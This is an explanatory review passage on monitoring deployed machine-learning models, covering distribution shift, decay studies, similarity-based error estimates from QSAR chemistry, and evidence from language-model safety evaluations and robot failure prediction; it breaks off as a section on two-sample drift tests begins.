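# Monitoring the reliability of deployed models through input similarity and distribution shift

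## What a monitor can see, and why similarity should matter

A machine-learning model learns from examples with known answers, and its developers estimate its accuracy by testing it on more examples of the same sort. Once the model is deployed, it receives inputs its developers did not choose, and the estimate becomes less reliable as those inputs change. Hospitals buy new scanners, fraudsters change their methods, and people ask a chatbot questions unlike those in the test set. Monitoring means checking, during use, whether the model still works. The direct check compares its outputs with the correct answers, called labels. Often labels arrive late, for only some of the inputs, or never, so operators examine the inputs instead. They measure how close each new input is to earlier cases with known outcomes (the reference data), and they test whether the inputs as a whole have changed since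 they collected those cases.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett et al., 2025) reviews 136 studies and describes changes in inputs and predictions as proxies for performance when labels are missing. The practice is far from settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, lists detecting drift (distribution shift that develops over time in a deployed system) among the open difficulties. In late 2025, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, issued a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asking how hospitals and manufacturers detect changes in input and output.

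### Inputs now, labels later

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Labels typically arrived after 24 to 72 hours for a score that predicts transfer to intensive care within a day, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis alert, 7 to 30 days for a risk estimate based on CT and MR scans, and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic aid in outpatient clinics. The intensive-care score ran 1.24 million times over 18 to 24 months, or roughly 2,000 times a day, so at any moment several thousand predictions had no label yet. By contrast, a missing blood value in the patient's record was visible as soon as the model ran.

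Using the model can also distort the labels that do arrive. If the ward team treats a patient early because of a high score, the patient may never be transferred to intensive care, and the useful warning is then recorded as a false alarm.

### Three ways for the failure rate to move

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $p(x)$ for the share of the stream that input $x$ makes up. The local error is the probability that the model is wrong on that input:

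$$e(x) = P(f(x)\ \text{is wrong} \mid X = x).$$

This is usually neither 0 nor 1. Two patients with practically the same X-ray can differ in whether they have the disease, and a language model can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The failure rate is the average of the local error over the stream (a sum here, an integral for continuous inputs):

$$R = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x).$$

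A chest X-ray classifier might err on 2% of images from scanner A and 20% of images from scanner B. If B supplies 10% of the images, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If B's share rises to 40%, the predicted rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. The rate more than doubles, although the classifier is as accurate on each scanner's images as before. An operator who knows the two error rates from old cases can predict the increase by counting images per scanner, without new labels.

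With primes for the later values, any change in the failure rate splits into two sums:

$$R' - R = \sum_x \big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)\,e(x) \;+\; \sum_x p'(x)\,\big(e'(x) - e(x)\big).$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of a new mix of inputs. In the scanner example it is 0.3 × (20% − 2%) = 5.4 percentage points, and the right-hand sum is zero. Suppose radiologists also adopt a new criterion for a positive reading, which raises the classifier's error on B's images to 30%. The true failure rate is then 13.2%, and the extra 4 points come entirely from the right-hand sum. The new criterion doesn't change the images, so the operator still predicts 9.2%.

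Local error also changes when somebody changes the model. A hospital that runs its own frozen classifier can rule this out, but a customer who calls a supplier's model over the internet often cannot. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences are probably due to run-to-run randomness, and a different answer can be a better one. But the questions were identical, so comparing inputs would have shown no change.

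So the failure rate can change because the distribution of inputs changes, because the relation between inputs and labels changes, or because the model changes. Input monitoring measures only the difference between $p'(x)$ and $p(x)$. The values of $e(x)$ have to come from old labelled cases, which assumes that those values still hold.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the reference data and deployment in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This distribution can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard terms for types of shift are based on which factor changes. The medical examples here come from Guan and colleagues.

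Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, as when a clinic applies a model trained on elderly patients to younger ones under the same diagnostic rules. The growing share of scanner B is another example. Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, as when a disease becomes common during an outbreak but affected patients look the same as before. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For instance, a revised clinical guideline can change the correct diagnosis for the same patient.

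Label shift is harder to handle because it changes both which inputs appear and how often the model is wrong on them. Suppose a faint shadow appears on half of the X-rays of sick patients and on 5% of those of healthy patients, and the classifier calls every image with the shadow healthy. When 2% of patients are sick, 5.9% of images show the shadow, and the classifier is wrong on 17% of them. In an outbreak with 20% sick, 14% of images show it, and the classifier is wrong on 71% of them. A monitor would detect the extra shadows, but an operator who applied the old error rate of 17% would expect these images to add 2.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate, when they actually add 10.

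In practice, the kinds of shift occur together, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens*. Many papers also use "concept drift" loosely, for any change in the data over time.

### How much models decay in use

An early attempt to count how often models get worse with age came from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired four standard model types with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Each simulated deployment trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. Their measure was the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) at that later date, divided by the same error at training time:

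$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)},$$

where $t_0$ is the date of training and $dT$ the age of the model. They reported degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, but gave no cut-off for how far the ratio had to rise before a pair counted. The 91% is therefore a count of pairs, with no information about the size of the loss. Nor is it a forecast for other fields: *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the point that it does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

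Vela and colleagues found that two models could age quite differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. The expected error of a frozen model can rise only if the inputs or their relation to the labels change, so they go too far in concluding that the causes of ageing should be corrected in the models and not in the data. Their screening of the datasets covered abrupt changes in the target variable and could have missed slow changes elsewhere. But the comparison does show that the same drift can harm one model and not another, so operators who replace a model have to estimate local error afresh for the new one.

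Newer studies also find decay, but at very different speeds. Holzinger and Colletti trained image models to tell male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks, which build their features from small patches of the image, lost up to 13.9 points of accuracy on years after their training data ended. The simplest network lost 7.1 points, but it was much less accurate to begin with. When sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier of forum questions fell from an AUC of about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than random ranking, within 52 weeks.

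Over four successive periods, fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) lost 24% to 30% of their F1 score, a measure that combines missed frauds with false alarms. F1 fell most steeply as the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. A change of that size can by itself lower F1 by about a tenth at most, so most of the loss probably has another cause.

However, a model's performance does not always decline steadily. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory load on 16 series and found no gradual worsening common to all of them. Instead, errors jumped in particular weeks. On one machine the errors were worse early on, which the paper attributes to the later data resembling the training series again.

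Most of this evidence comes from replayed historical data, but Kopanitsa studied four systems in real use, which ran unchanged for 18 to 24 months. AUC fell by between 0.02 and 0.07 from validation to the period after the first six months. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, declined sooner and further. The calibration slope, which should be 1, dropped to about 0.7 in two systems and to between 0.85 and 0.9 in the other two. The share of missing input fields tracked this decline in all four systems, while changes in patient demographics hardly tracked it. This single-author study of anonymised systems shows only associations, but it suggests that monitoring inputs can help reveal lost calibration without labels, provided the operator monitors the right ones.

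### The assumption behind similarity

To get from "this input resembles earlier ones" to "the model will probably do as well on it", one needs two things to be true of the local error. It must be stable, so that $e(x)$ today is what it was when the old labels came in. And it must be smooth, so that inputs close to each other have similar local errors. With a distance $d$ between inputs, one common way to write smoothness is

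$$|e(x) - e(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x'),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the error can change. The distance usually runs between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its inputs. If $L$ is 0.1 per unit of distance, an image half a unit away from one with a local error of 2% has a local error of at most 7%. For an image ten units from any labelled case the bound reaches 100% and is useless, which is the position of an operator whose hospital has just installed a scanner C.

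In practice, operators don't know $L$ and can't observe $e(x)$. Each reference case shows only whether the model was right or wrong on that case, so they average over many neighbouring cases. Smoothness makes that average meaningful. Suppose the embedding captures the patient's anatomy but discards the traces of the scanner. Images from A and B then lie side by side, and the error estimated from a mixed neighbourhood falls between 2% and 20%, which is wrong for both. Whether smoothness holds therefore depends on the choice of distance as well as on the model and the task. Stability can fail independently of smoothness, as it did when the radiologists changed their criterion.

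### One input, or the whole stream

Operators use these signals to make two decisions. The first is whether the hospital should rely on the classifier's output for a particular image or have a radiologist read it first, which requires an estimate of $e(x)$ for that image. The second is whether the failure rate of the whole service has changed enough to justify collecting new labels, retraining the model or halting the service, which also requires knowing how $p(x)$ has changed.

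A method that works well for one decision can be useless for the other. When scanner B's share goes from 10% to 40%, every new image still has plenty of close neighbours in the reference data, so a detector that flags only strange images raises no alarm while the failure rate climbs from 3.8% to 9.2%. Conversely, a single corrupted file may produce a confident and dangerous misreading without visibly changing the month's average. Guan and colleagues call the sudden kind a "hard failure" and the gradual kind a "soft failure".

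A change in the stream's inputs is a harmful shift only if it raises the failure rate by more than a stated tolerance. In the scanner example, the increase is well above a tolerance of 2 points. If the classifier had also erred on only 2% of B's images, the same jump in B's share would have been just as visible in the inputs, but the failure rate would have stayed at 2%.

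## Judging one input by its closeness to earlier cases

Operators usually estimate the local error $e(x)$ for a single image by turning the image into a list of numbers, measuring how far it lies from the reference data, and converting that distance into a predicted error. If the predicted error is too high, they send the case to a person.

Much of this procedure comes from chemistry, where researchers routinely apply models to untested molecules. These quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models predict an effect such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. A model's applicability domain is the range of molecules for which it predicts with a stated reliability. Regulators need to know that range because the EU's chemicals law, REACH, encourages companies to replace animal tests with predictions (Tetko, Sushko and colleagues, 2008, *Critical assessment of QSAR models of environmental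 toxicity against Tetrahymena pyriformis*).

### Choosing a representation

Chemists often describe a molecule by the fragments it contains. The popular Morgan fingerprint sorts the small fragments around each atom into 1,024 or 2,048 groups and records which groups occur. For images and text, operators usually take an embedding from an inner layer of a neural network, either the deployed model or a separate one.

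A distance can reflect only the differences that the representation retains. If a fingerprint puts two fragments in the same group, for example, the distance treats them as identical. Raw data, by contrast, retain many differences that are irrelevant to the task. *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, a blog post by the drug-discovery company Variational AI, illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Compared pixel by pixel, photographs of the same kind of object are no closer together than photographs of different kinds. A photograph of a Persian cat can be close to one of an electric fan if they share a pattern of light and dark.

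In feature collapse, a neural network maps quite different inputs to nearly the same embedding. This can happen because a classifier is trained only to separate the classes it has labels for, so it can discard differences that don't help with this. A classifier trained only to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs might place an X-ray with a tumour among the healthy ones, since no training label depended on a tumour. The tumour image then has many close neighbours that the classifier got right, so every score based on the embedding makes the prediction look reliable. Extra reference data won't help if the new healthy X-rays have nearly the same embedding as the tumour image. The classifier's confidence may not reveal the problem either, because the network computes it from the same embedding.

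An operator can reduce this risk by measuring distances in an earlier layer, or in a separate model trained on a broader task, but this brings back some of the irrelevant variation. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared layers and found that later ones were generally better for telling right predictions from wrong ones. No layer is best for every purpose, so the operator has to check on labelled cases which distance predicts the model's errors. Embeddings can also place inputs that look identical to people far apart, as happens with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model.

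### Measuring the distance

The most direct measure is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference case:

$$r_k(x) = \min\{r : \text{at least } k \text{ reference cases lie within distance } r \text{ of } x\}.$$

A single outlier in the reference data can make an unusual input look familiar if $k = 1$, but it would take ten such outliers if $k = 10$. A common variant averages the distances to the $k$ nearest cases.

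The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual cases with a summary of them. If $z$ is the embedding of the new input, $\mu$ the mean of the reference embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, then

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix corrects for features that vary together. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. A patient two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A patient two above in height and two below in weight has a distance of 8.9, although both are 2.8 from the average in a straight line. However, this measure treats the reference data as a single cloud. If the images from scanners A and B form two separate clusters, the mean lies in the gap between them, and an image at the mean gets a distance of zero even though the reference data contain nothing like it. Using a separate mean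 for each class or cluster fixes this problem.

In linear regression, chemists use leverage, $h = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$, where the rows of $X$ describe the training molecules. Leverage is the squared Mahalanobis distance rescaled by the number of molecules.

For fingerprints, the standard measure is Tanimoto similarity. With $x_{a,i}$ as the count of fragment $i$ in molecule $a$,

$$T(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i x_{a,i}\,x_{b,i}}{\sum_i x_{a,i}^2 + \sum_i x_{b,i}^2 - \sum_i x_{a,i}\,x_{b,i}}.$$

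If the counts record only whether each fragment is present, the Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either molecule. Molecules with 40 and 50 fragments that share 30 have a similarity of 30/60 = 0.5. The Tanimoto distance is one minus the similarity.

Askanazi and Grinberg (2023), in *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science*, wanted a measure that takes account of every reference case and gives near ones more weight. Their sampling distance is

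$$D_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/d_{ij}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance from input $i$ to reference case $j$. Ten cases at distance 1 give 0.1, and ten at distance 2 give 0.2. In a large dataset the distant cases dominate the sum. If 1,000 cases lie at distance 10, adding one at distance 0.1 lowers $D_i$ by only 9%. Before measuring, the two chemists removed the overlap between correlated features and weighted each feature by its importance to the model. These corrections gave a clearer relation between distance and error in 7 of their 12 datasets, and in 4 of the 7 the relation had been weak or absent before.

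All these measures ignore the model's answer. The trust score of Jiang and colleagues brings it in. Let $c$ be the class that the classifier predicts for $x$, and $\tilde c$ the closest of the other classes. The score is

$$\xi(x) = \frac{d(x, H_{\tilde c})}{d(x, H_c)},$$

where $H_c$ contains the reference cases of class $c$ after removal of a fraction $\alpha$ with the largest $r_k$, which may be outliers. The researchers used $k = 10$ and chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation. If the classifier calls an X-ray healthy, but the nearest healthy case is 4 units away and the nearest sick case only 2, the score is 0.5, which is a warning. With distances of 2 and 6 the score is 3. But an image 200 units from the healthy cases and 600 from the sick ones also scores 3, so a trust score can't replace a check for unfamiliar inputs.

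Jiang and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about how cleanly the classes separate, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for those inputs. Even the best possible classifier is often wrong when sick and healthy patients have nearly identical X-rays. The theorem therefore supports using the score to identify unreasonable predictions, but the researchers state that it does not guarantee that the score will detect wrong ones.

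Their analysis also shows why long embeddings are a problem. With $n$ cases in $D$ dimensions, one term in their error bound for locating a class's dense region shrinks only as $n^{-1/(2D)}$. At $D = 10$, halving this term takes about a million times as many cases. If the data vary in only three underlying directions, it takes 64 times as many, however long the embedding. In their experiments, the trust score beat the classifier's own confidence on data of low and medium dimension, but high-dimensional data were harder.

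### From a distance to a predicted error

If the operator knows whether the deployed model was right on each reference case, the simplest estimate of local error is the share of failures among the $k$ nearest:

$$\hat e(x) = \frac{\text{number of failures among the } k \text{ nearest labelled cases}}{k}.$$

Suppose the classifier misclassified 3 of the 10 labelled X-rays closest to a new one. The estimated chance of an error on the new X-ray is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 60% by Wilson's formula, which suits small counts. If it had misclassified none of the 10, the interval would still extend to 28%. With 30 errors among 100 neighbours, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%.

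But the hundredth neighbour is farther away than the tenth and may be a different sort of case. If the ten nearest X-rays all come from scanner B, but half of the hundred nearest come from A, using all hundred lowers the expected estimate from 20%, B's true error rate, to 11%. The interval doesn't account for this bias, because it covers only sampling variation and assumes that all the neighbours have the same local error rate as the new input.

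For models that predict a number, the operator estimates the likely size of the error. Clark (2009), in *DPRESS*, starts from the error on the closest training molecule $t^*$ and adds a term for the distance $d$ between it and the new molecule $u$:

$$\hat s_u = s_{t^*} + \gamma_{t^*}\,\frac{d_{t^*,u}}{d_{00}}.$$

Here $s_{t^*}$ is the model's error on $t^*$, and $d_{00}$ is the overall spread of the training data. To get $\gamma$, Clark leaves out each training molecule in turn, predicts it from the rest, and distributes the squared error over the remaining molecules, giving larger shares to closer ones. Molecules in regions where these predictions were poor therefore have a large $\gamma$. If the error on the nearest molecule is 0.2, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the relative distance is 0.6, the predicted error is 0.5. In effect, this is the smoothness assumption with a separate $L$ for each neighbourhood,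 estimated from data.

Clark tested the formula on 304 inhibitors of COX-2, an enzyme that anti-inflammatory drugs target, by training on 75 of them and predicting the other 229. The predicted errors agreed well with the observed ones, but only when the formula included the distance term. When the training set was unrepresentative, the predicted errors were too large rather than too small.

A cruder method requires no assumption about how error varies with distance. Tetko and colleagues sorted molecules by distance, divided them into groups, and calculated the standard deviation of the errors in each group. With one of their best distance measures, the standard deviation was 0.25 log units in the closest group and 0.80 in the farthest. If a failure is defined as a miss of more than 0.5 log units (a factor of about three in concentration) and errors are roughly normal, the failure rates are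 about 5% and 53%.

Whichever method an operator uses, the errors must be measured on cases that played no part in building the model. One of the models that Tetko and colleagues examined had an apparent error of 0.24 log units in leave-one-out testing on its training molecules, but 0.51 on new ones. Its builders had chosen 109 descriptors from more than 1,000 using the same molecules they later tested it on. Across all the models, 47 combinations of model and distance measure showed no significant relation between distance and error. Only 3 did when the researchers repeated the choice of descriptors within each round of testing, because misleadingly low errors on familiar molecules had hidden most of the relations.

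### Setting a threshold

Chemists often derive the threshold from the distances within the reference data. A group at the University of North Carolina used

$$D_T = \bar y + Z\sigma,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average distance of a training molecule to its nearest neighbours, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those distances, and $Z$ is usually 0.5. If the distances were normally distributed, about 31% of the training molecules would themselves fall outside this domain. Another convention sets the limit for leverage at three times the average. For Tanimoto distance, Variational AI mentions cut-offs of 0.4 or 0.6. None of these numbers depends on how often the model is wrong beyond the line, so they are hard to defend to anyone who has to bear the cost of its errors.

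A threshold based on costs is better founded. If a radiologist's reading costs €20 and an uncaught misreading costs €400, a reading is worth its cost when the local error exceeds 20/400 = 5%, assuming the radiologist would catch the error. The X-ray with 3 failures among its 10 neighbours needs a reading, since the low end of its interval is 11%. The X-ray with no failures among its 10 neighbours may also need one, because its local error could plausibly be as high as 28%. The operator needs more labelled cases near it before clearing it for automatic handling.

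The threshold also determines how many warnings are genuine. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all cases fail, and the detector flags a share $\beta$ of the failures and a share $\alpha$ of the successes. By Bayes' rule, the share of warnings that are genuine is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

With 5% failures, 80% of them flagged and 10% of successes flagged, only 30% of warnings are genuine.

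In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted a warning before a robot's movement goes wrong. The robots used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers used labelled test runs to set a warning threshold that limits both false alarms and missed failures. If the calibration data couldn't support both limits, the method returned no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the limit for false alarms. When it did return one, both limits held in every trial on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of trials. The statistical guarantee therefore depends on how closely new inputs match the cases used to set the threshold.

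### Evidence from molecules and materials

Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004) ran an influential early test at Merck, reported in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, using 20 of the company's own activity datasets. They held back some molecules, predicted their activity from the rest, and looked for a measure that separated accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. The two that worked well were a molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity to it.

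Molecules with the closest match or the most neighbours in the training set had the smallest errors, regardless of the modelling method or molecular description. The similarity measure could use a different description from the model, which is convenient when monitoring a model whose inner workings are inaccessible. But the trend was weaker for many of the chemically diverse training sets. It also seemed stronger in datasets where similar structures tended to have similar activities, as one would expect if closeness helps only where the property changes smoothly. A close neighbour is a poor guide at an activity cliff, where a small change in structure greatly changes the activity.

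Tetko and colleagues compared 14 measures of six types on 12 models that predict toxicity to *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, a single-celled organism. They used 644 molecules for training and 449 for validation. Four of the types were distance to nearest neighbours, leverage, Tanimoto distance, and the error in reconstructing a molecule's description from a compressed version. The other two used the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models applied to the same molecule. One compared the pattern of predictions with the patterns for training molecules, and the other measured the spread of the predictions.

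Ensemble spread, measured across the separate research groups' models, ranked first for all 12 models on the training set and for 11 of 12 on the validation molecules. For one neural-network model, the average error was 0.19 log units for the training molecules with the smallest spread and 0.78 for those with the largest. A nearest-neighbour distance separated low-error from high-error molecules less well, with averages of 0.31 and 0.57. On the validation molecules, however, the two measures performed about equally for this model, so the advantage of ensemble spread may be smaller for new molecules than the rankings suggest.

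The researchers treat ensemble spread as another distance to the training data, since models tend to disagree about molecules unlike those they were trained on. Spread is a distance only in a loose sense, because it depends on the models' predictions, while Tanimoto distance can be computed before any model exists. Still, the spread of one ensemble also predicted the errors of models built by quite different methods, which suggests that the same molecules were hard for all of them.

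Predicting errors in advance proved harder than ranking them afterwards. Tetko and colleagues calibrated each measure on the training set and applied it to the first set of validation molecules. The best measure described the errors significantly better than a single average error for only 6 of the 12 models. It mostly overestimated the errors, though the predicted and actual averages differed by only about 0.06 log units.

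The same calibration showed how narrow an applicability domain can be. An estimated 67% of the training molecules had prediction errors no larger than the laboratory measurement error, compared with an estimated 17% of 3,182 industrial chemicals produced in large volumes in the US and 10% of 48,774 substances in a European inventory. A company that reported only the accuracy on the training molecules would have badly misled a regulator about its model's usefulness.

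Askanazi and Grinberg extended the test beyond molecules. Seven of their 12 datasets covered material properties such as the formation energy of crystals, and the other five included bicycle rentals, energy use and forest fires. They trained a support vector regression model on each dataset, sorted the held-out cases into equal groups by sampling distance, and averaged the error in each group. The error rose with distance in 11 datasets, smoothly in about half of them and with strong fluctuations in the rest. In four datasets they examined more closely, every severe miss was in the two most distant of the ten groups, although these were only two to three times as far from the reference data as the two closest.

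The exception was predicting the burned area of forest fires, where distance had no relation to error. The two chemists attribute this to features that contain little information about the target. That is plausible, because a fire's size may depend on things the data don't record, so fires with identical records could burn very different areas. It also means that a lack of close neighbours is only one source of error, and in some datasets not the main one.

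All three comparisons used held-out cases from existing collections. They show that closeness can be used to rank predictions within one body of data, but none tested a model on inputs that arrived years later from a changed source.

### Evidence from language models and robots

Evaluators of language models often have to decide which prompts to test further. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, through two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. A response failed if an automated judge found it harmful or found that the model had not properly refused a harmful task. The researchers first generated five responses to each prompt. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row, so many risky prompts looked safe at this stage. The researchers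 then generated 150 new responses to every prompt. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in Qwen's first round, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the second. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 such prompts (3.8%) did.

The researchers tested whether first-round results could predict these hidden failures. One simple score was the share of a prompt's 20 nearest neighbours, by embedding, that had failed at least once in the first round. Another was the prompt's average similarity to the five closest prompts that had failed. The researchers also trained a classifier, built from decision trees, on the embedding and features of the text. For each method, they took the 10% of apparently safe prompts ranked riskiest and counted how many more hidden failures these contained than a random 10%.

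| Ranking method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82× | 1.64× |
| Share of 20 nearest prompts that failed | 2.31× | 1.82× |
| Similarity to 5 nearest failed prompts | 2.40× | 1.68× |
| Logistic regression | 1.63× | 1.54× |
| Trained decision trees | 2.54× | 1.87× |

The neighbour scores came close to the trained classifier and beat logistic regression, which had the same information. The 95% interval for the classifier's result on Qwen runs from 2.30 to 2.81, so its lead over the neighbour scores may be due to chance. The neighbour scores' performance is more impressive because the researchers kept prompts with the same harmful intent together when they split the data, so no prompt could get its score from a near-copy.

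Although the ranking was 2.5 times better than chance, the riskiest tenth of prompts contained only 25% of Qwen's hidden failures. The judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of 200 sampled responses. Its mistakes affect both the first-round data and the outcomes, so if it consistently misjudges responses to certain kinds of prompt, part of the apparent pattern may come from the judge.

Podolinsky and colleagues compared distance scores with a trained detector for predicting robot failures. They used two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T, and two sets of simulated household-type tasks, LIBERO and LIBERO-X. The distance scores measured how much closer the model's embedding was to steps from failed runs than to steps from successful ones. The trained detector, called a probe, was a small neural network that had learned to predict failure from the same embeddings. The researchers scored each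 method by the share of failures it flagged in advance, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score at most about 20%.

| Test | Mahalanobis, familiar tasks | Probe, familiar tasks | Mahalanobis, unseen tasks | Probe, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 85.7 | 75.1 | 40.2 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO, GR00T | 70.7 | 70.5 | 29.2 | 47.4 |
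| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 69.6 | 67.9 | 30.6 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.4 | 67.0 | 22.3 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 71.2 | 67.8 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 43.0 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 25.8 |

On new runs of familiar tasks, Mahalanobis distance matched or beat the probe in four of six tests. On unseen tasks, it did worse than the probe in all six, and when the robot needed a skill absent from the training data, it did no better than random alarms. A likely reason is that the embedding of an unseen task lies far from both the failed and the successful runs, so the small difference between the two distances carries little information. The probe can learn which parts of the embedding matter for failure, although it also lost much of its accuracy on unseen tasks.

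The researchers developed the probe themselves, so they had an interest in its success, but they also published the results where the distance scores did better. The probe was also faster, taking about a thousandth of a second per step. A version of the distance score that compared each step with all stored steps took over a third of a second per step on an ordinary processor and needed 3 GB of memory.

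### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection is a large research field that develops scores to separate inputs resembling the training data from inputs that don't. Many of its papers present these scores as a way to catch a model's errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) objects that these papers instead test whether the score recognises images from another dataset. Its example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. The classifier may correctly label an ape of a breed missing from its training data and mislabel an ordinary bear, yet the usual test gives a detector credit for rejecting the ape and accepting the bear.

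Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and a classifier gets 20 of them wrong, along with 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 100, but it would catch only 20 of the 65 errors and send 80 correct answers for review.

Jaeger and colleagues propose to rank all cases by the score, accept a top-ranked share of them, record the error rate among the accepted cases, and average this rate over all possible shares. With four cases and one error, a score that ranks the error last gets (0 + 0 + 0 + 25%)/4, or about 6%. A score that ranks it first gets 52%. They used this measure to compare methods from four research fields that had rarely been compared before. The test images included tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras, artificially corrupted pictures and objects of new classes. The simplest method performed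 best overall. It uses the classifier's ordinary confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class.

This result is a serious problem for monitoring a classifier by unfamiliarity alone. It is less damaging to the local error estimate, which uses the model's own failures on nearby cases and so is already directed at the target that Jaeger and colleagues recommend. If the model has misread many bears in a familiar neighbourhood, the estimate there is high, as it should be. Unfamiliarity is still a direct sign of error when the input belongs to a class the model doesn't have, because every answer it can give is then wrong.

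Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which higher confidence did not reliably mean a higher chance of being right, and they found that their trust score did better than confidence on data of low and medium dimension. The image results of Jaeger and colleagues don't contradict this, because the trust score did less well on high-dimensional data. Some suppliers also give customers a model's answer without its probabilities, so labelled neighbours may be the only information a customer has for judging an answer.

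Operators can also combine distance with the model's confidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a method that finds an input's nearest training cases in every class and combines its similarities to them with the classifier's output probabilities into one score. Ensemble spread, which performed best in the toxicity comparison, also uses the models' outputs. These results suggest that signals from the model work better than distance alone, at least for ranking predictions on data similar to the reference data. An operator who already has the model's confidence should therefore test on labelled cases what a distance adds to it.

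### Does error have to grow with distance?

Variational AI argues that prediction error may grow with distance from the training set only because the models are weak, although chemists tend to treat this growth as unavoidable. The company used data on how strongly molecules block 37 kinases, a family of enzymes that drug developers often target. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 3 for molecules close to the training set, and by a factor of 10 and then about 26 for molecules farther away. The trend was similar for nearest-neighbour averaging, decision trees and the company's own neural network. On ImageNet, by contrast, an image classifier with 81% accuracy did as well on photographs far from its training images as on close ones. The company reasons that if image models can extrapolate, stronger models and more data should let chemists do so too. This would help chemists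 greatly, because the vast majority of drug-like molecules are more than 0.6 in Tanimoto distance from any molecule tested on the common kinase targets.

The comparison is unfair. Variational AI measured distances between images in raw pixels, and its own examples show that pixel distance is almost unrelated to what a photograph depicts. A flat curve against that distance doesn't show that errors are unrelated to unfamiliarity. Image models do lose accuracy when their inputs change in ways that matter, as Holzinger and Colletti's yearbook classifiers did on later decades. A proper test would measure distance in an embedding that captures the content of the images. The company also markets its models as able to go beyond the usual applicability domain, so its case needs independent support.

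Even so, the company is right that no law is involved, since the smoothness condition doesn't require local error to rise with distance. Sheridan and colleagues found the same trend with every method they tried, but all the methods learned from the same limited data and may have shared the same weakness. The robot results show that the usefulness of the warning can also depend on the detector. On unseen tasks, the probe extracted a usable warning from embeddings in which Mahalanobis distance found little or none. The rate at which error changes with distance depends on the combination of model, representation and data, so operators have to measure it for their own system, using labelled cases at several distances, including some well outside the current applicability domain.

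## Detecting a change in the distribution of inputs

Operators can detect a rise in scanner B's share of images from 10% to 40% only by looking at the stream as a whole, not by scoring images individually. They look for such changes with a two-sample test, which compares a batch of old inputs (the reference window) with a batch of recent ones (the current window).

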